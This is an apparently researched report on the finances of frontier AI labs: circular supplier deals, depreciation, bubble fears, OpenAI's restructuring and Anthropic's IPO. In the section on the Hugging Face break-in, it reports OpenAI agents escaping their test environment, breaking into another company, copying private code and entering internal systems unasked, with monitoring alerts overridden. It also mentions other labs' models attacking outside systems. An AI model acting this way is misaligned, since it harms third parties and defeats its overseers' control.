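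Some suppliers invest in the companies that buy from them. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing power, and Google and Amazon do the same with Anthropic. Critics call such deals circular because some of the money the seller invests returns to it as revenue.

According to Alphabet's filing, Google owns a minority stake in a joint venture called Crux AI, which has signed a contract worth $16.8 billion to Google. Alphabet counts the contract in its backlog, which is revenue that customers have agreed to pay but Alphabet has not yet earned.

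This can mislead, as an example with invented sums shows. Suppose Google put $2 billion into such a venture, other investors put in $8 billion, and the venture spent all of it on Google's products. Google would report $10 billion of revenue before anyone had paid to use any AI. But $2 billion of that revenue would be Google's own money, and the other $8 billion would come from investors who hoped that customers would appear later.

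The deal is an ordinary investment in a distributor if customers come, but if they don't, Google loses both its stake and the future sales. The Crux contract makes up only 3% of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog, so its failure would do little damage. A large lab's failure would do more, because it would reduce the value of the suppliers' stakes and the demand for their computing at the same time.

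Guarantees also tie suppliers to the success of other companies. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises covering other companies' data centres and power equipment. Under some of them, Alphabet pays if a building's tenant cannot. Broadcom has similarly promised to cover most of any shortfall on Anthropic's chip debt. Such promises make lenders more willing to fund a young company, so more building can start before there is revenue to pay for it. They also mean a lab's failure could hurt firms that seem to have little to do with it.

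### The yearly cost of one year's chips

Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years it stays useful and call each year's share depreciation. Google said about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. The calculation below applies Google's split to all four companies.

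| Step | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in 2026 | $730 billion | Midpoint of the companies' forecasts |
| Share spent on equipment | 65% | Google's split, assumed for all four |
| Equipment bought | $475 billion | 65% of $730 billion |
| Useful life | 6 years | Google's figure, assumed for all four |
| Yearly depreciation | $79 billion | $475 billion divided by 6 |

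OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026. Spread over six years, the equipment bought in this one year would therefore cost the equivalent of three quarters of that revenue each year. If better chips made the equipment worthless after three years, the yearly cost would be $158 billion. Fitzgerald expects spending of about $1 trillion in 2027, which, again spread over six years, would add $108 billion a year on the same assumptions.

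The comparison overstates the burden because the equipment also serves Google's searches, Meta's advertising and thousands of other cloud customers. But it also understates the burden, because the labs cannot spend all their revenue on hardware and the calculation leaves out buildings, electricity and interest.

Depreciation also lags spending. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on new assets. On the assumptions above, the equipment Alphabet bought that quarter will add about $1.4 billion to its costs every quarter for six years. Profits can look healthy while spending rises and fall later, even if spending stops.

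The companies must pay for these chips and leases whether or not they bring in revenue, which gives them a strong reason to keep their data centres busy. Once a company owns a chip, it gains from renting it out at any price above the cost of running it. If demand is lower than expected, labs might therefore get cheaper compute at first. The commitments could also make owners reluctant to support a long pause in AI development, although they could still earn money from existing models if the pause covered only the training of stronger ones.

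### What the money does to speed

The equation Tadepalli used for software progress can roughly estimate how much the extra compute speeds up that progress. A lab whose research compute grew 2.5-fold in a year would make progress about 1.5 times as fast with the same research labour. If its spending stayed flat, getting more compute per dollar might increase its compute only about 1.2-fold, and progress would be about 8% faster. On this estimate, most of the gain from compute comes from higher spending. The result depends on the equation's exponents and assumes that a lab's research compute grows in line with chip sales.

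It is harder to tell how much of that spending comes from rivalry. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the expense over 25 years, but that is "not the world that we live in". He also argued that Amazon's $220 billion in spending for the year would still not meet demand, according to 智通财经's *AI基建竞赛持续升温* (2026). Jassy's remarks fit two explanations: Amazon may be hurrying because customers would otherwise go to a competitor, or because they are ready to pay now.

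Google may also be building data centres to defend its search business. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and some investors fear that people will ask an AI instead. Google could lose revenue if it doesn't build, so it has a reason to do so even if AI earns less than search did.

Pressure from shareholders explains the latest spending less well. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after its October results, although revenue from Google Cloud had doubled. Slow growth in search was one reason, and the analyst Luke Lango thought investors were punishing Alphabet for using shareholders' money to build. Alphabet kept its forecast for 2026 and said that spending would rise significantly in 2027. This suggests that its managers believe in the investment, or fear falling behind, enough to accept a lower share price.

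Money cannot always buy compute quickly. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* describes two finished facilities in Silicon Valley that stood idle because local utilities could not connect them to the grid. Meta's planned sites in Louisiana and Texas will not supply compute for its models before 2028. Companies must also order chips early, and Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

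When chips and power are scarce, a lab that offers more money may take capacity from a rival without adding to the total. Some of the money becomes profit for the seller. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so only about 25% of what customers paid covered the cost of making its products. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter. High profits encourage Nvidia and its competitors to expand production, but new factories and power lines take time to build. The size of the boom in 2026 therefore probably overstates how much it speeds up AI development today and understates how much it will do so in 2028.

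In Gan's model of the race, compute keeps growing whatever the labs decide, so even a large cut in capability research causes little delay. Decisions about data centres help to determine whether compute can keep growing like that. A company that stops building today could therefore affect the pace of the race several years from now.

### What the money does to direction

A company with large yearly bills has good reason to prefer products that sell now. The clearest example is coding agents, programs that write software, which probably drove much of the labs' growth in 2026. Businesses already pay programmers well, and a customer can check fairly quickly whether the code works. Coding agents also use a lot of compute, which helps a company that needs to fill its data centres.

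But labs would have reason to build coding agents even without the debts. Besides bringing in revenue, the agents speed up AI research by helping the labs' own researchers write code and run experiments. It is therefore hard to show that the need for revenue has changed what the labs work on. Any effect would be easier to see in research that neither earns money nor speeds up other research, such as some safety work, but labs publish too little about their budgets for outsiders to check.

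Meta's new AI model, Muse, is expensive to run. The company told investors that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year so that it can become profitable. Some of Meta's researchers will presumably work on lowering costs instead of developing new abilities. But their work also helps with new abilities, because a model that needs fewer chips to run leaves more for research.

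The largest builders also describe their aims differently. Fitzgerald counted how often companies mentioned superintelligence when presenting their results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Google. Jassy talked about cloud customers and revenue, while Zuckerberg described Meta's quarter as progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". They were all addressing investors, so their statements may reflect what managers think will please shareholders more than what the companies want. Even so, Amazon can justify its spending without believing in AGI, and its data centres will still help a lab that is trying to build AGI.

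### The argument over a bubble

A bubble forms when people pay far more for something than its future earnings can justify. It can form around a technology that works and that people want, if investors expect too much from it too soon.

People who see a bubble in AI point first to the cost of building data centres. Before the spending increases of 2026, the consultancy Bain & Company estimated that covering this cost would take about $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about a twentieth of that. To reach $2 trillion on their own, they would have to double their revenue slightly more than four times in about four years, though other companies' AI sales also count towards the total.

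The spending also depends on a few customers. TweakTown cites a *Financial Times* report that its success depends on OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies continuing to raise money. Circular deals add to this worry because they make demand look stronger than it is. Lenders have sometimes backed away. In December 2025 the investment firm Blue Owl Capital pulled out of talks to help finance a $10 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI.

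In November 2026, two days after Anthropic went public, the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost more than 4.5%, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November after reports that the American securities regulator was examining possible accounting problems. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) puts the fall in the company's market value since its October peak at about $2.7 trillion.

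Nvidia's 14% fall is weaker evidence of a bubble than its size suggests. The company's founder, Jensen Huang, had recently resigned as chief executive, and the regulator's investigation may find nothing wrong. Three days before the fall, Nvidia had forecast higher sales for the next quarter. It would matter a great deal if the regulator found that Nvidia had overstated its sales, because many people use them to judge demand for AI.

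The best reply to the sceptics is that customers are paying. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comfortably exceeded its spending on compute. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion while its profit margin widened to 36.2%, which would be unusual if Google were cutting prices to fill unused data centres. Lango concluded that Alphabet's problem is paying for the construction rather than finding customers.

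Adding the labs' revenue to Google's would count some money twice, because labs are large cloud customers, and part of what they pay Google may come from investors. Revenue from people who use Claude or ChatGPT is better evidence of demand because it comes from outside the labs and their suppliers. That revenue has grown quickly enough to show that many people will pay for AI, but it does not show that demand will keep doubling, as the commitments for 2027 and later require. The spending looks justified if growth continues at close to the 2026 rate and dangerous if growth slows before the debts fall due, especially for companies without another profitable business.

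### What a crash would do to research

If share prices fell, existing data centres would keep running, and their owners might rent them out cheaply. In Tadepalli's equation, a lab that kept its researchers but whose research compute stopped growing for a year would keep making progress at the same rate, without the acceleration that more compute brings. A crash would therefore be more likely to stop progress from speeding up than to stop it altogether, unless labs went bankrupt or had to give up much of their compute.

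The damage would also be uneven. Google and Meta could pay for research from advertising, while a lab that needs new investors every year might have to use its chips for paying customers first. Smaller cloud companies with heavy debts could fail, although somebody would probably buy their chips. Projects that had not started would suffer most, so the effect on compute might appear two or three years later, when those data centres should have opened.

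A slower race would not necessarily be safer. In Gan's model, catastrophe is less likely with two racing labs than with three, which suggests that a crash could help if it removed a competitor. But Gan also assumes that safety research continues at a steady share of compute. A lab short of money might cut safety work that brings in no revenue before it cut development of its next product. If only a few firms were competing, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' warning about limits on compute would also apply to a crash, since it could leave each firm with less to spend on precautions.

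## OpenAI's change from non-profit to trillion-dollar company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research lab with no shares or products. By November 2026, investors were buying its shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Much of the evidence about this change is public because two of the founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, fell out and went to court, and each side released old emails that helped its case.

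### A counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI lab at the time. Altman suggested a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world but pay its researchers like the staff of a successful start-up.

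The founders announced $1 billion in pledges. Musk had pushed for a large figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Far less arrived; OpenAI later said it had received under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* puts Musk's share at $38 million. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind's total expenses were about $442 million.

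In 2017 the founders concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, more than a charity could raise, and they discussed starting a for-profit company. The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's plan could make him the dictator. In the same email, Sutskever asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive and how that fitted his political goals. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

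These emails are good evidence that the founders sincerely believed they needed capital, since they agreed on this in private while disagreeing about most other things. They also show that a struggle for power began before OpenAI had any revenue.

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, between Musk's departure and that last email. The company worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...", so it promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. It also warned that it expected to need substantial resources. Although OpenAI hoped to avoid a race, it committed itself to working at the cutting edge because it believed advocacy alone would not be enough.

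### A limit on profit

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. Investors and staff could earn money from it up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. The first investors' limit was 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The company advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

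Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. OpenAI agreed to run its models on Microsoft's cloud, so much of the money went back to Microsoft as payment for computing. In return for its investment, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, but only until OpenAI reached AGI. The non-profit's board would decide when that had happened, so it could cut Microsoft off from the most valuable systems. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had since agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's earliest investors.

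Once OpenAI had investors, it needed products. It began selling access to its models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved staff onto competing products. This is one of the clearest cases of one lab speeding up another, because Google reacted quickly and already had similar technology that it had been slow to release.

The attempt to balance Google also added competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI, so three of the five leading American labs, including OpenAI itself, came from that attempt. In most of the racing models described earlier, extra competitors raise the chance of disaster, but those models cover only accidents, not the founders' other fear, that a single company would control AGI. More competitors may make that less likely.

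### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Sutskever was one of the four directors behind the decision. The other three held no shares in the company, and the whole board's legal duty was to the mission. The 2019 structure was meant to allow this sort of decision.

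Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered him and Brockman their own new research lab and promised jobs to any OpenAI employee who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, eventually including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned on 22 November, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the new board.

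Employees had a strong financial motive to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms without him. Employees also had other reasons to sign the letter. The board had given almost no explanation for firing him, many of them admired him, and few would have wanted to be among the last to sign. It is impossible to tell from the letter alone how much each motive mattered.

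Microsoft's job offer probably mattered more than the shares, because it made the staff's threat to leave believable. Microsoft already ran the computers and had a right to use the existing models, so if the staff had moved there too, the board would have controlled a company with very little left.

Sam Altman's dismissal is weak evidence on whether money overrides safety, because accounts of its cause differ. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and other accounts give concerns about safety and commercial pressure a larger part. The dismissal is better evidence of the limits of the board's power, since the directors could legally remove a chief executive but could not uphold the decision when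 the staff and the largest investor opposed it.

Better evidence about the direction of research emerged the following year. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligent systems. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised compute. Leike had reason to be bitter and soon joined Anthropic, but the compute promise is easier to check than his general complaint, and OpenAI has not shown that it kept that promise.

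### The restructuring of October 2025

The limits on profit became harder to keep as OpenAI asked for more money. The table lists the main steps, with any valuations investors set.

| Date | Money | Valuation | Terms that affected OpenAI's structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | $1 billion in pledges | None | Non-profit, no investors |
| July 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | Not published | Limited returns, with the non-profit in control |
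| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank | $300 billion | The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025 |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Ordinary shares with no limit on returns |

The investment terms of 2024 and 2025 are the most direct evidence that capital changed OpenAI. Investors made billions of dollars conditional on OpenAI making a specific change by a deadline.

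OpenAI had planned for the non-profit to give up control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is registered. These officials supervise charities in their states. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

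| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.3% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

The foundation's stake has shrunk as the company has sold new shares, but its control does not depend on its stake because it has a special right to appoint the company's directors and can replace them at any time. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its 22.5% stake is worth about $280 billion, which would make it one of the richest charities in the world.

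In exchange, the foundation gave up its claim to everything above the old limits. The trade is good for the foundation if the company becomes only moderately valuable, since the limits might never have applied. But if AGI turned out to be worth many trillions of dollars, the old arrangement would have sent most of the gain to the non-profit, while the new one leaves most of it with shareholders. The founders had designed the limits for this case, so giving them up mattered more than the change in legal form. The foundation does receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

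The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not what shareholders would earn.
- A safety and security committee, which belongs to the foundation, can demand precautions and stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation must have at least one other director who does not.
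- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes important changes to its governance.

On paper these rules are stricter than the duties of an ordinary company. Their weakness is that, when the deal was signed, almost every director of the foundation also sat on the board of the company it was supposed to oversee. The board of 2023 also had strong legal powers, yet its decision to fire Sam Altman was reversed within days.

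The new agreement also protects Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board can no longer cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by announcing AGI. An independent panel of experts has to confirm any such claim, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032, even after AGI.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it, and the old emails support this. It also said he was now trying to slow down a competitor of his company xAI.

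The trial also made public parts of Brockman's private journal. In late 2017 he wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and he asked himself what would bring him a billion dollars. The journal is strong evidence of what Brockman was thinking, but it shows only one founder's mixed motives during a quarrel, and OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had picked out the worst lines.

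On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the nine jurors stopped at the first question on their form. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims without deciding whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

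### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They copied private code there and entered some of OpenAI's internal systems. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI concluded that they were trying to complete the tests and that its training may have accidentally rewarded similar behaviour.

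OpenAI admitted in a technical report that it had missed earlier signs. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced the break-in, and that staff on duty decided the test could continue.

A month after that admission, the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed warnings to top executives months before the break-in. They wrote that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of the story. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra precautions followed.

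This is better evidence than most of what outsiders know about labs, because the newspaper saw the emails and they date from before the accident. They record a choice between speed and caution, and the reason for it. But the employees are anonymous, and OpenAI has not published the full exchange. The emails also don't show why the release date mattered so much. Investors, competition from Anthropic and impatience would each have led to the same choice.

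OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve its safety work faster. In the same article, Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security said he thought OpenAI's defences were typical of a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its systems. Saxe has a commercial interest in security, but his remark is consistent with the emails.

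Carelessness about security at OpenAI also seems to predate its largest funding rounds. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story, dates the first internal complaints to before the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI already had Microsoft's money then, but it had few customers and far less competition, so some of the problem may come from its habits as a young research lab.

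### What OpenAI did afterwards

The break-in briefly slowed OpenAI down. Altman said it had forced the company to pause model training and that the industry might have to pace its development, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its next major model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) lists further changes, including closer monitoring, safeguards that start earlier in development, and more compute for studying how the models reason. These measures took money and time while competitors kept working, which counts against the idea that OpenAI's need for capital always overrides caution. However, Astra models were on the market by November.

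In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the break-in. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company was punishing them for speaking out or for working closely with outside evaluators. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it agrees with their safety recommendations. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence behind the firings. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now be slower to raise concerns.

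Before its planned share listing, OpenAI also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the reasonable defence that specialists who work beside the engineers may have more influence than a separate team whose warnings nobody acts on. But specialists are easier to overrule one at a time than as a team.

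### Raising money without a listing

OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public. By the end of September 2026 it had postponed the listing, and Altman said he wanted to "get our feet under us" first, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*.

The break-in may have been one reason OpenAI postponed its listing, since a newly listed company would find it awkward to announce another long pause to shareholders who had just bought in. OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had suggested a valuation of $1.2 trillion when OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. A public sale at the lower figure would have been embarrassing, especially with Anthropic about to list. OpenAI still needed the money, so it went back to private investors.

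OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that by late October the company had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and that the American investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round. The first $11 billion arrived in early November, and the total reached $15 billion a few days later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC. People close to the deal expected the final total to be up to $20 billion.

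金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026) attributes the smaller round to falling AI share prices and fear of the industry's huge spending, and does not mention the break-in. Four months after its agents attacked another company, OpenAI was worth almost 50% more than in March. Investors may have judged that the damage was small or that OpenAI would fix the problem. The higher valuation also fits Trout's argument that companies face little market penalty for harming people who never bought their product, since the main victim was another company and not OpenAI's customers.

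Governments have put more pressure on OpenAI than investors have. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in August. California sued on 16 November, and the *Los Angeles Times* reports that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim. The emails about monitoring could matter a great deal to the case, because a company that was warned of a danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

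### Did capital erode the mission?

OpenAI needed billions of dollars because it chose to compete in building AI models, as well as because of its mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Its defenders can argue that it had no choice, since a charity with $130 million could not have trained the models that made OpenAI important, and a lab without important models would have had little influence over how AGI arrives. The founders' emails strongly support the first claim, but the second is an assumption. A group could try to make AGI benefit everyone by testing other companies' models, publishing safety research or advising governments, all of which cost far less. OpenAI rejected that course in its charter.

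Critics can point to several commitments that weakened as the sums of money grew. OpenAI removed the limits on profit, the directors who tried to use their independence lost their seats, and the safety team apparently never received the compute it was promised. OpenAI used to describe its aim in its tax filings as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 omits both "safely" and the words about financial return. The newer wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter, so this change alone proves little, but the other changes are hard to explain without money.

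The two arguments can both be right about different periods. Until 2019 OpenAI looks like an organisation that needed capital and tried to limit what investors could ask in return. From 2023 funders and shareholders could usually get those limits changed. The main exception was the non-profit's control of the company, which survived because two attorneys general had the power to block the deal.

Capital is a less certain cause of the security failures of 2026. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their own profits, yet both, like Anthropic, have reported that their models attacked outside systems during testing. That suggests a cause common to all the labs, such as competition or the difficulty of containing very capable agents. OpenAI has disclosed the most incidents, which might reflect greater pressure from investors, weaker security or a more thorough search of its own records.

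The restructuring gave OpenAI's safety committee the power to stop a release, but the agents did their damage earlier, during testing. It is also unclear whether the committee ever heard about the two employees' emails. If it did not, the safeguard failed because executives kept a safety decision to themselves. If it did and let the tests continue, directors who were required to consider only the mission made the same choice as executives who had a release date to meet. California's lawsuit may reveal which happened, because the state can demand the committee's records.

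## Anthropic's attempt to compete and stay cautious

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI from late 2020 onwards, largely because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. Like OpenAI, their new company needed billions of dollars from investors to pursue an aim that the investors might not share.

### The argument for joining the race

Anthropic's founders assume powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" that it is better for careful developers to lead AI development than to leave the lead to others.

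Anthropic explained much of its reasoning in a 2023 essay on its core views. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. Training them costs more than a charity can raise, but a company with good products can raise enough. If a careful lab succeeds, and customers and recruits prefer its precautions, rivals will have to match them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

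Critics reply that a careful company still adds to the race by competing. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in a 2022 essay that people are too quick to treat AI as an arms race they have to join. She argued that winning is worth nothing if the technology is likely to destroy whoever builds it, and that each new entrant leaves everyone less time to prepare. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, so a more careful builder would fail too.

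Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the risk behind this objection. Adding a third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If that lab almost stops its capability research, the chance is 57%, still slightly higher than without the third lab. But the labs in the model are otherwise alike, so the comparison leaves out anything a careful lab might teach the others or persuade governments to require, and the founding argument depends on those effects being large.

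Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which is good evidence that the founders meant what they said. OpenAI's release also fits their claim that the technology would have arrived without them.

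The writer Gwern Branwen discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in October 2022 and came away believing that the company would study the strongest models but let others release them first. If that was ever the policy, it ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on most standard tests. In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic had already predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Companies tend to exaggerate when raising money, but this prediction is an argument for moving quickly.

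### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), the prospectus of 26 October 2026 lists revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier.

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
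| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 |
| Staff | 3.15 |
| Other operating costs | about 1.7 |
| Operating loss | 0.69 |
| Net loss | 80.7 |

About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from a rise in the value of Anthropic's shares. Investors had bought notes that they could later exchange for shares. If an investor paid $1 billion for such a note and the shares it could become then doubled in value, Anthropic would owe the investor something worth $2 billion. It would record the difference as a loss, although no cash had left the company. Most of the remaining loss was also non-cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, partly because of when customers paid and bills fell due.

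The business was also improving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026) puts operating income in the second quarter at $974 million, which implies a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the prospectus, reports that revenue grew another 45% in the third quarter. That was slow for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz attributes it partly to stronger competition from OpenAI.

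Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion. Its shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, about a third above the offer price of $83, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $88.91 the next day.

Anthropic's public offering was the largest stock-market listing in history. Anthropic (2026) reports that it received $91.6 billion, including money from extra shares that the banks running the offering chose to buy. Seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion in a private sale at the same price. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and that $12.5 billion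 of the private sale replaced money that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised.

Anthropic will need the cash because, by the time of its final prospectus, it had committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A single equipment lease accounts for $125.2 billion over five years. Customers have committed to spend much less. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half, and many customers can leave whenever they like, but Anthropic may have to pay for computers even when it isn't using them.

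These contracts make caution more expensive. A company that paused the release of new models could lose customers to a rival within weeks and still owe its suppliers for years. Anthropic could afford a short pause, though. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion of cash in October, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing. Together, these would cover more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from October 2026. The pressure comes from commitments due in later years, which Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing.

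Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. Amazon and Google rent it computing power, sell its models to their own customers and own 14.6% and 13.4% of its shares, respectively. Their shares carry no general vote, but contracts give suppliers other kinds of power, such as deciding when Anthropic can draw on promised funding. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used such rights to pressure Anthropic. PitchBook (2026) reports that Anthropic also rents computing power from xAI, another competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic says that cloud companies have sometimes refused to supply as much as it wanted, which helps to explain the xAI deal.

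### How Anthropic described the danger to investors

*Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with AI agents, and that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The prospectus also mentions that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but only briefly according to Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Amodei has been much blunter in public. If Mowshowitz is right, the need to look like a normal company changed what Anthropic told potential investors.

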